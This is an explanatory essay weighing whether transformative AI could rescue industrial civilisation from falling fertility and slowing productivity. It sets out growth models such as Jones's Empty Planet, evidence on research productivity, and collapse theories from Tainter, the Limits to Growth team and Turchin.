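# When transformative AI might arrive, and whether a singularity would remedy civilisational decline

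## What is meant by a singularity, by civilisational decline, and by a remedy?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No system has done that yet, and forecasters disagree about when one will, or whether any will. This question has become linked to whether industrial civilisation is declining. In most rich countries, people have too few children to replace themselves, productivity grows more slowly than in the mid-twentieth century, and many citizens no longer trust the institutions that govern them. Some people who take both subjects seriously expect advanced AI to rescue civilisation, while others think it will bring down a civilisation that might otherwise have survived.

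The economic commentator James Pethokoukis (2026), in *Is progress possible in an empty world?*, called it "an amazing coincidence" that smart machines are emerging just as humanity starts to shrink. Worldwide, he noted, people are probably already having too few children to keep the population constant in the long run. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whom he quotes, believe this has never happened before in human history, even during wars or pandemics, which would mean that the supposed cure has no precedent either.

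### Terms for advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters define the details differently. One requires a system to pass a fixed set of tests, while another requires it to outperform most professionals in every desk job. This difference alone can put their predicted dates many years apart.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. This definition allows more than one threshold. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, used two in a conversation at Davos in January 2026, published by the World Economic Forum. He thought AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, and smarter than humanity collectively by about 2030 or 2031.

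The terms AGI and superintelligence describe what a system can do, whereas transformative AI describes its effect on the world. A machine that matched skilled humans at every desk job might change little for years if regulators or a shortage of electricity held it back, while one that was bad at most things could still transform the economy if it were excellent at something like designing new materials. Transformative AI is the more useful term here because reversing a decline would depend on AI's effects.

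### Two senses of "singularity"

In growth theory, a singularity is a date at which output or technology becomes infinite. In GovAI's webinar *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, the economist Ben Jones distinguished two kinds of growth explosion. In a "type one" explosion, the growth rate keeps rising, perhaps to very high levels, but income stays finite at every date. In a "type two" explosion, income becomes infinite at a definite date.

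An economy that grows at a steady 2% a year keeps doubling about every 35 years. If the growth rate instead rises in proportion to the size of the economy, it is 2% at today's size, 4% when the economy has doubled and 8% when it has quadrupled. With today's output set at 1, the equation is dY/dt = 0.02Y², and its solution is Y = 1/(1 − 0.02t). The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the one after that 6.25. Infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years, so the formula gives infinite output at year 50.

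No real economy produces an infinite amount of anything. Jones granted that a true singularity might be a fantasy, since some tasks may resist automation and physics sets limits. A sensible reading of such a model is that growth would accelerate until something left out of the equation limited it.

In common use, "singularity" means AI-driven change too fast for people to foresee or follow. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, treated "technological singularity" as another name for an "intelligence explosion". By that they meant a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. This definition does not require infinite output, or even fast economic growth, so showing that income cannot become infinite refutes the growth-theory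 singularity but not the common one.

### Stagnation, decline, collapse and extinction

People who say that civilisation is failing may mean any of four conditions, which differ widely in how bad they are and how long they last.

Stagnation means that living standards or technology stop improving but do not collapse. Japan is the usual example. In an interview for Conversations with Bill Kristol, the investor Peter Thiel said that Japan grew vigorously from the 1870s by copying what worked elsewhere, then stalled in the 1980s, when it had caught up and had nothing left to copy. Even in Japan, growth became very slow rather than stopping, and the country remained rich and orderly.

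Decline is a long fall in population, output, knowledge or the capacity of institutions. South Korea shows how steep a fall in population can get. Its fertility rate in 2023 was 0.72 births per woman, according to The Asia Business Daily, while holding a population constant takes about 2.1 (replacement fertility). At South Korea's rate, each generation is about a third the size of the one before. Nobody knows whether the rate will persist, but if it did for two generations, 100 people of grandparents' age would have about 12 grandchildren between them.

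Collapse is a rapid, large loss of population, institutions and economic complexity. Around 1200 BC, the palace states of Mycenaean Greece fell within a few decades. Their bureaucracies disappeared, along with the script their clerks used, and archaeologists have found far fewer inhabited sites from the centuries that followed. Yet people went on living there, and about four centuries later Greeks were writing again, in a new alphabet.

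Extinction, like that of the Neanderthals roughly 40,000 years ago, leaves no possibility of recovery. The wider term "existential catastrophe" covers human extinction and any permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

### Where the hope of rescue came from

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, stated the hope boldly in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he wrote that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far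 behind.

The argument does not show that each improvement makes the next one easier to find, a gap that growth economists later took up. Good did recognise the problem of control. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Roanoke College quotes his remark that such machines "could even make useful political and economic suggestions".

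The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He knew that the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word before him, but thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he wrote, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". When the thirty years ended in 2023, no machine of the kind he described existed.

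Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, made the idea popular and hopeful. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) set the date at 2045 and presented the event as a merger of people with their machines, more a promotion for humanity than the end of its era. A website of Kurzweil's writings also carries Vinge's essay, under the title *What is the Singularity?*

### Who states the hope today

Good believed that survival was at stake, but he was not writing about falling birth rates or slow productivity growth. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the fullest recent statement linking AI to those problems in *Marc Andreessen: The real AI boom hasn't even started yet* (2026), an episode of the Lenny's Newsletter podcast. By his figures, American productivity growth in his lifetime has run at about half its pace between 1940 and 1970, and about a third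 of its pace between 1870 and 1940. He also pointed to births, which have fallen below two per woman in many countries, including China and the United States. He concluded that "we actually need AI to work", both to raise growth and to do the jobs for which there will be no people, and said that the timing "has worked out miraculously well".

Musk came to a similar view in stages. In 2021 he told a Wall Street Journal event that civilisation would "crumble" if people did not have more children (Hou, 2021). In October 2024 he named AI as the most serious short-term threat and global population collapse as the most serious long-term one, The Asia Business Daily reported. At Davos, in the World Economic Forum conversation, he also presented AI as a solution. He said of giving everyone a very high standard of living, "I think the only way to do this ...", and suggested that robots could look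 after the elderly because there are not enough young people to do it.

By early February he was applying the same reasoning to public debt. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that the United States was "1,000% going to go bankrupt", and would fail as a nation, without AI and robots. The federal debt then stood at $38.5 trillion, with interest of about $1 trillion a year. The mechanism is reasonable enough, since a debt is easier to service when the economy, and therefore tax revenue, has multiplied. The claim that nothing else could work is much harder to defend, because governments have reduced heavy debts before through higher taxes, lower spending and inflation, though these measures were rarely popular.

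Thiel claims less than people attribute to him. He has argued since 2011 that technological progress outside computing slowed sharply around the 1970s. In The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel*, from 2026, he added that stagnation cannot last, because budget deficits, student debt and the overproduction of PhDs all presuppose a lot of future growth. If he is right, stagnation tends to turn into decline. According to *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thiel thinks AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. He was more guarded in the interview. Asked what could undo the slowdown, he said that progress "can happen in the private sector", and he brought up AI mainly to complain that universities had contributed so little to it. He also said that technology is "not a panacea for everything".

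All three men have a financial interest in the answer. Musk's company builds humanoid robots, Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, and Thiel was an early investor in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. These interests do not make them wrong, but they are a reason to check each part of the claim.

### The rescue claim as five conditions

A remedy, in the strict sense, acts on the cause of an illness and leaves the patient alive. For AI to be a remedy for civilisational decline, five conditions must hold.

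| Condition | Kind of claim | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decline is real and will not correct itself | Forecast | There is nothing to rescue, and AI must justify its risks on other grounds |
| 2. Transformative AI arrives before decline prevents it | Forecast | The people, money or stability needed to build it run out first |
| 3. AI acts on the causes of decline | Forecast | Decline continues alongside cleverer machines, or speeds up because of them |
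| 4. The transition does not itself bring catastrophe | Forecast | The cure is worse than the disease |
| 5. The result is worth the risk by the standard one holds | Value judgement | The rescue might work, and one should still not attempt it |

The first condition is a forecast that depends on what one chooses to measure. Thiel favours the speed of travel, which peaked with Concorde, and the output of scientists. He told The Harvard Salient that the world trains around 100 times as many PhDs as in the 1920s, so if science advances only as fast as it did then, the average scientist is 99% less productive. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025), a rejoinder on a University of Washington faculty page, replies that his view of progress is "narrow and romanticized", because small advances combine and accumulate into large ones. The two positions are less opposed than they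 sound, because Thiel's arithmetic concerns progress per scientist, which can fall by 99% while total progress holds steady. Total progress may not hold steady, however, if a falling birth rate stops the number of scientists from growing.

What counts as a "cause" in the third condition depends on which loss one fears. Fewer births eventually mean fewer researchers and fewer new ideas, and living standards suffer. This is the mechanism behind the "Empty Planet" result of Chad Jones, the other economist at the GovAI webinar. AI that did research could keep producing new ideas even if births did not rise. Someone who fears poverty would consider that a remedy, but someone who fears the disappearance of South Koreans would say it only relieves a symptom, and would say the same of Musk's robot carers and Andreessen's machines filling vacant jobs.

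The fourth and fifth conditions are easy to confuse. How likely AI is to cause a catastrophe is a question of fact, even if the evidence is poor, while how much risk of catastrophe to accept in exchange for escaping decline is a question of value. The answer to the second question depends on the alternative, since stagnation like Japan's is far milder than collapse, and on whether one counts only people now alive or also the generations that extinction would prevent. *Elon Musk warns of risk of extinction of humanity*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, reports that Musk puts the chance of extinction from advanced AI at 10 to 20% and still thinks an age of abundance more likely. Someone else could accept the same odds and conclude that nobody should build advanced AI. The site's details deserve some caution, because it also calls The Economist a German publication.

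People who expect AI to hasten a collapse deny the third or fourth condition. Those who deny the third may think that AI will not affect the causes of decline or will make them worse, for instance by weakening struggling institutions. Those who deny the fourth expect AI to do the damage directly, through war, misuse or loss of control. Either group can agree with Andreessen about birth rates, productivity and even dates.

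The rescue claim is true only if all of its conditions hold, so it is less likely than any one of them. If someone gives the first condition an 80% chance, and each of the next three an 80% chance provided the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. These figures are only illustrative, and the remaining 59% includes the good outcome in which decline corrects itself and no rescue is needed.

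## Would a shrinking population bring economic growth to an end?

The best-developed argument that decline is real and will not correct itself is that birth rates are falling, and fewer people will eventually produce fewer new ideas. In standard growth models, income per person then stops rising but does not fall.

### How fast births are falling

Demographers usually track births with the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have over her life if, at each age, she had them at the current rate for women of that age. The worldwide rate was 5 in 1950, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025). By 2024 it was 2.3, and 63 countries with 28% of the world's people had passed their peak population, according to the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024). The UN's central projection has world population peaking at 10.3 billion in 2084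 and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100.

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect population to peak almost thirty years sooner, at about 9 billion around 2056, if current trends continue. In *Terra Incognita*, a paper dated 10 August 2026, they estimate world fertility this year at no more than 2.19, against the UN's 2.23, according to a news report, *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*. They also put global replacement fertility at about 2.2 instead of the usual 2.1, mainly because more children die young in poor countries. They admit that a difference of a few hundredths of a birth is smaller than the error in the statistics, so nobody can say in which year fertility fell below replacement.

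The strongest part of their case is the births that governments have already counted. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that recent births in 37 countries were 9.3% below the UN's projections, a shortfall of about 1.65 million. Few of the surprises are in rich countries. Fertility in 2025 was about 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.35 in Iran. Such errors compound, because girls who aren't born today won't become mothers in the 2050s.

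Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to 236 countries and territories, separating what their fertility rates had in common from each country's own trend. The common part peaked in 1978, while 219 of the national trends are falling and none is levelling off, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They think none of the usual explanations fits this pattern, and blame "modernity itself", which makes it expensive to have a third child and easy to have none. Because children come in whole numbers, the average can drop quickly. If every second woman has one child fewer, a rate of 1.8 falls to 1.3. They call this explanation speculative, and it would be hard to test, since almost every country has modernised in some way.

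### Why growth depends on the number of people

A tractor can plough only one field at a time, but any number of factories can use its design at once. Economists call ideas "nonrival" for this reason, and Paul Romer made this property central to growth theory in 1990.

Suppose a country doubles both its workers and its tractors. With the same designs, it produces twice as much, but income per person stays the same. If the extra people also come up with better designs, everyone can use them. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, however many people share it.

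Ideas also cross borders. South Korean living standards depend on what people discover in America, China and Germany as well as in Seoul, so the population that matters is the combined population of all the countries producing ideas.

### The Empty Planet result

Chad Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asked what the usual models predict if the number of people falls for good. His basic set-up has three equations:

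- Output: Y = A^σ × N
- Ideas: growth rate of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)
- Population: N = N₀ × e^(−ηt)

Here A is the stock of ideas, N is the number of people, η is the rate at which the population shrinks, and α is how productive people are at finding ideas. If λ is below 1, people duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their discoveries. If β is above 0, each advance makes the next one harder. Setting σ to 1 makes A and income per person, Y/N, grow at the same rate, which simplifies the algebra.

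In the simplest version, β is 0 and λ is 1, so the growth rate is proportional to the population. If income per person grows at a rate g today and the population shrinks at a rate η, income will be growing at g × e^(−ηt) after t years. These rates add up to g/η over the whole future, so income per person approaches e^(g/η) times its present level. Jones sets both g and η at 1%. Growth is then 1% this year, about 0.99% next year and 0.98% the year after, and the rates for all future years add up to 100%. With continuous compounding, that multiplies income by e, or about 2.7. Jones calls this outcome, in which income levels off while the population dwindles towards zero, the Empty Planet.

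If ideas also get harder to find, growth slows for two reasons: there are fewer people looking, and each of them finds less. Moving all the A terms to one side gives

A^(β−1) dA = α N₀^λ e^(−ληt) dt

Integrating from today into the indefinite future, and using the fact that today's growth rate g equals αN₀^λA₀^(−β), gives

final income ÷ today's income = (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

With β = 3, λ = 1 and both rates at 1%, this is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. With β = 2 and λ = 3/4, it is about 1.9. In the long run, people would be only 60 to 90% richer than they are now.

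The table applies the same formulas to three rates of population decline, assuming growth is 1% today. Each cell gives the income ceiling as a multiple of today's income, and the number of years until half of the increase has happened.

| Population falls by | Ideas no harder to find (β = 0, λ = 1) | Harder (β = 2, λ = 3/4) | Harder (β = 3, λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 7.4 (about 250 years) | 2.5 (133 years) | 1.9 (86 years) |
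| 1% a year | 2.7 (97 years) | 1.9 (73 years) | 1.6 (49 years) |
| 3.35% a year | 1.3 (23 years) | 1.3 (25 years) | 1.2 (18 years) |

For his example of a population shrinking by 1% a year, Jones gives half-lives of 85 to 133 years, and around 250 years for the simple model. But those figures fit a decline of 0.5% a year. At 1%, the slowdown comes considerably sooner than his text suggests.

The ceilings are very sensitive to the inputs. Jones (2020), in an earlier draft with the same title, assumed growth of 2% today and got ceilings of 7.4 and 1.9 times current income. These match the top row of the table because only the ratio of growth to population decline affects the ceiling. The bottom row uses the rate that Fernández-Villaverde associates with a fertility rate of 0.75, far below any global projection above.

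### Levelling off is not impoverishment

In these equations, income per person cannot fall, because the stock of ideas never shrinks. The last few people on the Empty Planet would therefore be richer than the average person is today.

In the simple model, a century of 1% annual population decline would leave each person about 88% richer but the world economy about 31% smaller, because only 37% of the people would remain. That would be a problem for anyone who has lent money to a government, because debts and pension promises are more or less fixed sums and would have to be paid from a smaller economy. Musk's worry about the American debt makes more sense on these grounds than as a prediction that people will become poor.

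A real society could do worse than the one in the model, which leaves out ageing. The Economics Observatory, a British website where economists write for the public, points out that without a rebound in births the working-age share of the population would settle at a permanently lower level, which would reduce income per head, other things being equal. Societies can also lose knowledge. Jones mentions the economist Michael Kremer's observation that Tasmania's stock of technology shrank over thousands of years, though Kremer doubted that such losses mattered much for the world as a whole.

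In Jones's models, growth ends only if the population keeps falling. A constant population of any size keeps finding ideas, and living standards rise without limit, although more and more slowly if ideas get harder to find. A world that shrank to three billion people and then held steady would therefore avoid the Empty Planet outcome.

Jones considers two ways a shrinking society might compensate. First, each person could have more machines and buildings to work with. But capital wears out at 3 to 5% a year or more, and Jones doubts that populations will shrink by more than about 1% a year, so the surplus would not last. Second, people could become better educated. This would sustain growth only if each generation gained more than the last from the same sixteen years of schooling, and Jones knows of no evidence that this happens.

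A larger share of people could go into research, particularly in countries where few can do so now. This might keep growth going for decades, but the share cannot rise above 100%. Machines that did research would remove this limit, which is why economists studying AI often start from the same equation.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The lower ceilings depend on β, and Jones takes its value from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), which he wrote with Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The four economists picked things that researchers were trying to improve, and divided the growth rate of each by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that a pay rise for scientists would not be counted as an increase in their number. If ideas were as easy to find as ever, the same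 number of researchers would keep producing the same rate of growth, and the ratio would stay flat.

They found that research productivity had fallen sharply in almost every case. The number of transistors on a computer chip had doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law, but keeping this up took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell in farming, in medicine and within individual companies. For the American economy as a whole, it halved about every 13 years, so research effort had to double that often to keep growth steady. This is much the same pattern as Thiel's 99% drop in output per scientist, but measured more carefully.

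A β of 3 means that once productivity has doubled, it takes eight times as many researchers to keep it growing at the old rate. For most of the twentieth century the rich world kept adding researchers, which hid the problem. A falling population would make it harder to keep adding them. The economist Robin Hanson has used similar reasoning to estimate how much innovation is left before a long pause.

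Research productivity might have fallen because the easy discoveries are gone, or because universities and funding agencies have become worse at supporting good work, as Thiel suspects. The two explanations look alike in the data, but a government could do something about the second. If bad institutions explain part of the fall, the true β is lower than 3, and having fewer people would do less damage.

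### Why delay can become a trap

So far, the population in Jones's model has fallen at a fixed rate. He next lets people choose how to divide their time between work and raising children. Parents like having descendants, but they ignore the chance that their child will discover something useful to strangers. They therefore have fewer children than would be best for everybody, and if their wish for descendants is weak enough, the population shrinks.

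Economists often compare such an outcome with the choice of an imaginary planner who takes all the effects into account. Jones found that this planner may choose the Empty Planet, even though one would expect the planner to want more children for the extra ideas they would produce.

The reason lies in what one more child is worth. In the simplest version of the model, the ideas people produce in a steady state have a social value of

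z = σg/(ρ + βg)

measured in years of consumption per person. Here g is the growth rate of knowledge and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. If knowledge is growing, z is positive, and the planner has a reason for wanting more children that parents lack. As the population shrinks, g falls towards zero and takes z with it. By then the stock of ideas is so large, compared with the number of people adding to it, that another child would make almost no difference. The planner now values children only as much as their parents do, and makes the same choice.

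Such a society can settle into either the Empty Planet or what Jones calls the Expanding Cosmos, in which a growing population keeps getting richer. It can reach the Expanding Cosmos if it adopts the best policy soon enough. If it waits too long, even perfectly wise and public-spirited rulers would no longer think it worth changing course.

This result comes from a model and depends on what counts as "best" when the choice determines who will exist. Jones judges outcomes by the welfare of a family line and grants that economists have no single accepted standard. His planner can also set the birth rate, which no real government can do. Singapore has committed almost S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year, Aris reports, and its fertility rate fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025.

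### Do lower birth rates make workers more productive?

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, reach a much more optimistic conclusion from seven decades of data. They compared birth rates in 107 countries in 1950 with growth in output per working-age adult from 1970, when the babies of 1950 were reaching working age, to 2020. They adjusted for each country's income in 1970 and its numbers of younger and older workers.

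A country with one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 went on to have about 26% more output per working-age adult, or nearly half a percentage point of extra growth a year. There was no clear difference in total output. Lower birth rates had a smaller positive effect on wages in 722 local labour markets across the United States.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that when young workers are scarce, firms invent and adopt machines to replace them. Places with lower birth rates produced more patents for labour-saving technology. They also looked at deaths in the Second World War, because military deaths removed mostly young men while civilian deaths left the age structure largely unchanged. Military deaths predicted higher output per worker later, but total war deaths predicted lower output. This suggests that any benefit comes from a shortage of young people, not from a smaller population overall.

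The country result is fragile. When Acemoglu and colleagues adjust for education, urbanisation and world region together, the estimated effect shrinks from 23 log points to 4, with a standard error of 12, so it could easily be zero. The economics blogger Noah Smith takes this as a sign that something else about low-birth-rate countries, such as their institutions, explains their growth. The American result holds up better, but Smith suspects that it reflects talented people moving to cities like Boston and San Francisco, which happened to have low birth rates in 1940. He also points out that failing to find an effect on total output doesn't show that there is none. The estimate is so imprecise that output could have been a quarter higher or lower.

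Fernández-Villaverde, whom Smith quotes, objects that the data contain nothing like today's birth rates. He calculates that a fertility rate of 1.56 would leave about 40% of the population after a century, while a rate of 0.75 would leave about 3.5%. Evidence about the move from large families to small ones may be of little use for predicting what happens at 0.75.

Even if the finding is right, it hardly bears on the Empty Planet. Acemoglu and colleagues compared countries during a period when world population more than doubled. Japan could have few babies and still use ideas from everywhere else. A shrinking country may do well by adopting machines that a growing world has invented, but that does not show that a shrinking world would invent them. The paper is better evidence against the fear that ageing countries must become poorer over the next few decades.

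### Could birth rates recover?

*Terra Incognita* allows for a small rebound in fertility, because annual births dip and then partly recover when women postpone having children. Larger rebounds have usually not lasted. According to *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026), of 55 countries and territories where fertility had dropped below 1.5 by 2006, 40 later saw a rise of at least 0.2, but in 32 of those 40 it has since fallen back below 1.5.

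Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, measured how many children women had over their lifetimes, which avoids the distortion that occurs in annual rates when women postpone births. Where that number has fallen low, it has never recovered. They add that government incentives can change annual rates a lot while barely changing family size, presumably because many couples just have a child they already planned sooner.

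A slower recovery could come from groups that go on having large families. Jones gives the example of Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, whose fertility rate has been above seven children per woman in recent decades. If such a group made up 1% of a population and doubled each generation, while the rest shrank by a quarter each generation, it would be the majority after five generations, or roughly 140 years. The population would be growing again by then, so it would avoid the Empty Planet outcome.

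The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that children from large families will have large families themselves, and over the past two centuries most descendants have not. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick guess in the conclusion to *Terra Incognita* (quoted in Sawyer, 2026, *New Paper*) that only very religious societies will sustain a fertility rate of even 1.8. They allow that AI or a change in the population's makeup could overturn their forecast.

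The timing of a recovery in fertility would matter as much as whether it happened. *Long-term population projections* finds that humanity's eventual stable size depends on when fertility starts to rise back towards replacement. If it never does, four-fifths of all births that will ever occur have already happened.

### The environmental case for fewer people

Not everyone regards this as bad news. In 1968 the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and the biologist Anne Ehrlich warned in *The Population Bomb* that overpopulation would bring famine and environmental ruin. According to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*, they failed to foresee improvements in farming and medicine that let the population double to eight billion, although environmental damage did get worse.

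Adair Turner, a former chair of Britain's financial regulator, makes a more moderate argument. O'Sullivan reports in *Two prominent economists talk up population decline* that Turner thinks fertility between 1.5 and 2 children per woman probably serves human welfare better than a rate above replacement. A gently falling population would put less strain on nature and make climate change easier to deal with. O'Sullivan, who writes for a group that campaigns against overpopulation, adds that a country that doesn't have to keep building houses and roads for more people can spend the money on better equipment for its workers. Turner concedes that a fertility rate as low as South Korea's could cause trouble if it lasted for decades.

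Fewer births would probably come too late to help the climate much. The IMF's article gives projections for 2050 ranging from 8.9 billion people to a little over 10 billion, even though the fertility rates behind them differ by almost one child per woman. Governments that want to stop adding carbon to the air by mid-century will have to do it with roughly the same number of people either way. There is a stronger case that fewer births would help forests, fisheries and wildlife, which would still benefit from lower demand for land and food in the 22nd century.

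Jones leaves natural resources out of his equations because, he argues, having more of them per person cannot keep income growing indefinitely. He asks whether a lone Robinson Crusoe with a whole planet's land to herself would be rich. She probably would not, but a few billion people with more room and cleaner rivers might be better off than their incomes suggest.

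## Do theories of collapse show that civilisation is heading for one?

In Jones's models, living standards level off above today's as the population shrinks. A collapse would need some other mechanism, and four well-known theories offer one. Such theories tend to share a few weaknesses. A scholar may study only societies that fell and overlook others that had the same symptoms and survived, define collapse so loosely that any bad decade counts, or postpone the predicted date whenever it passes without a collapse.

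### Tainter: complexity that stops paying

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter published *The Collapse of Complex Societies* in 1988. Naked Capitalism's *Is a Tainter Style Collapse in Our Future* (2011) sets out his argument. Societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, specialists and rules. All of these use energy, which in a farming society means grain and labour, so the energy needed per person rises. People first try the solutions that use little energy and work well, and later ones bring less benefit for the same energy. Eventually the society uses so much energy to maintain itself that it has nothing in reserve for a bad harvest or an invasion. It then rapidly loses much of its complexity, which is how Tainter defines collapse.

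According to a summary on Econlib (2010), Tainter thought such a society usually can't cut back before that happens, because its parts depend on each other and elites resist any simplification that would leave them worse off. He added that "collapse may be the most appropriate response", which might have been true for Roman peasants who no longer had to pay taxes.

The fall in research productivity described earlier is a good example of diminishing returns in Tainter's sense, but spending with diminishing returns can still bring a net gain. If a ministry's first million brings five million in benefits and its tenth brings two, the return has fallen by 60%, but the tenth million is still worth spending. The danger begins when an extra million brings less than a million in benefits, and nobody has worked out how to measure that for a whole society. An essay on Resilience, a website about the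 limits of industrial society, argues that climate change and soil loss put us past the midpoint of the curve, though it describes our position as open to interpretation.

Tainter's main cases were the Maya, the Chaco settlements of New Mexico and the western Roman Empire, all of which collapsed. The Byzantine Empire, which he discussed in later work, suggests that orderly simplification is possible. In the seventh century it lost its richest provinces to Arab armies, switched to a cheaper army and a simpler administration, and lasted until 1453.

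The cause of collapse is also in some doubt. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) turned Tainter's theory into a small model in which energy flows from natural resources through the economy to a bureaucracy. Complexity rose and fell much as Tainter described, but it fell because resources had become harder to exploit, and cutting the bureaucracy did not restore prosperity. Tainter's own position is similar. In *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies* (1996), he wrote that problem-solving systems eventually need growing energy subsidies to avoid collapse. His university, Utah State University, reports that he expects the true cost of our dependence on fossil fuels to become clear over the next century. That period is too long to provide a useful test of the theory.

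### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, did produce a timetable. The team built World3, a computer model of the world's population, industry, farming, resources and pollution. In the model, population and industry each feed their own growth. As resources run down, industry has to put more of its capital into extracting them, which leaves less for farms, services and replacing old machines. Industrial output falls first, then food production, and finally population, because more people die.

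The book's team did not offer its twelve scenarios as predictions. Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* corrects the persistent claim that the scenarios showed resources running out by 1990. Every turning point in the published graphs comes after 2000. Herrington compared data available in 2019 on ten variables with four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Outcome | Variables it fitted best |
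|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical patterns continue | Collapse, from scarce resources | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | The same, with twice the resources | Collapse, from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Decline without collapse | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, small families and deliberate limits on industry | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

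The counts add up to more than ten because Herrington credited every scenario that tied. The two leading scenarios barely differ before 2020, so she acknowledged that the data could not distinguish a collapse from a fairly soft landing. The best-fitting scenario also assumes technical progress that should have cut pollution by 10% between 2000 and 2020, but carbon dioxide emissions rose over that period. If a scenario can fit this well when one of its main assumptions has failed, its good fit up to 2020 is weak evidence for its projections for 2040.

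Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and used a computer to adjust up to 35 of the model's parameters to fit data from the past fifty years. The average error fell by 18%, and in the new version, collapse comes between 2024 and 2030 because resources run short. Some of the fitted values are odd. The average life of industrial equipment rose from 2 years to 15, the delay before pollution does harm rose from 20 years to 116, and labour-force participation came out at 102%.

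Nebel and colleagues say that the timing of the peak "cannot be relied upon", and that industrial production shows no turning point yet. They cite a fall in the human development index after 2019 and a rise in the death rate in 2020, but those were pandemic years, and they concede that World3 cannot reproduce a pandemic.

The date of the collapse has moved less than critics sometimes suggest, since the original standard run already showed a sharp decline from about 2030. The cause keeps changing, though. In 1972 it was resource depletion. Around 2000 Jørgen Randers, one of the original authors, switched to pollution because fossil fuels had turned out to be more plentiful than the standard run assumed, and Nebel and colleagues have since returned to resource depletion. Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, a guest post on a blog, uses motor vehicles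 as a stand-in for the whole economy and has world population falling from about 2030, more than two decades before the peak that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect. They expect population to fall because of fewer births, whereas in World3 it falls because of more deaths, so a falling population alone would not show that the model was right.

According to *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026), defenders reply that the details hardly matter because most runs end in collapse whatever the assumptions. But the runs are not independent. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026), a preprint, argues that World3's design makes every path based on growth end in collapse. The economist Robert Solow objected in 1973 that scarcity raises prices, which encourages people to find substitutes. World3 has no such price mechanism, so more runs would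 not show whether he was right.

### Turchin and the unrest of the 2020s

Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to modelling history, made a forecast with a date on it, and people have been able to check it. His structural-demographic theory, which builds on work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone, says that states become unstable when wages lag behind the economy, too many people compete for elite positions, and the government is in debt and distrusted. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, multiply the three pressures together:

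political stress = mass mobilisation × elite competition × fiscal distress

Fiscal distress is debt as a share of GDP, times the share of people who distrust the government. Mass mobilisation rises when wages fall relative to GDP per head, and when more of the population is urban or in its twenties. For the elite term, let e be the elite's numbers relative to the population, w the relative wage, λ the share of people in the labour force and s the number of government jobs per person. Elite income, relative to GDP per head, is (1 − λw)/e. The elite term is the inverse of this income times e/s, which comes to

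e² ÷ [s(1 − λw)]

If the elite doubles while wages and the number of government jobs stay the same, this term quadruples, because each member's share of the surplus halves and twice as many people compete for each job. Because the three pressures are multiplied together, a 20% rise in each raises political stress by 73%.

The American version of the model calculates the size of the elite from wages rather than counting its members directly. The calculation is based on the assumption that more people rise into the elite whenever wages are below a certain level. Two of the three pressures therefore depend heavily on the same wage data.

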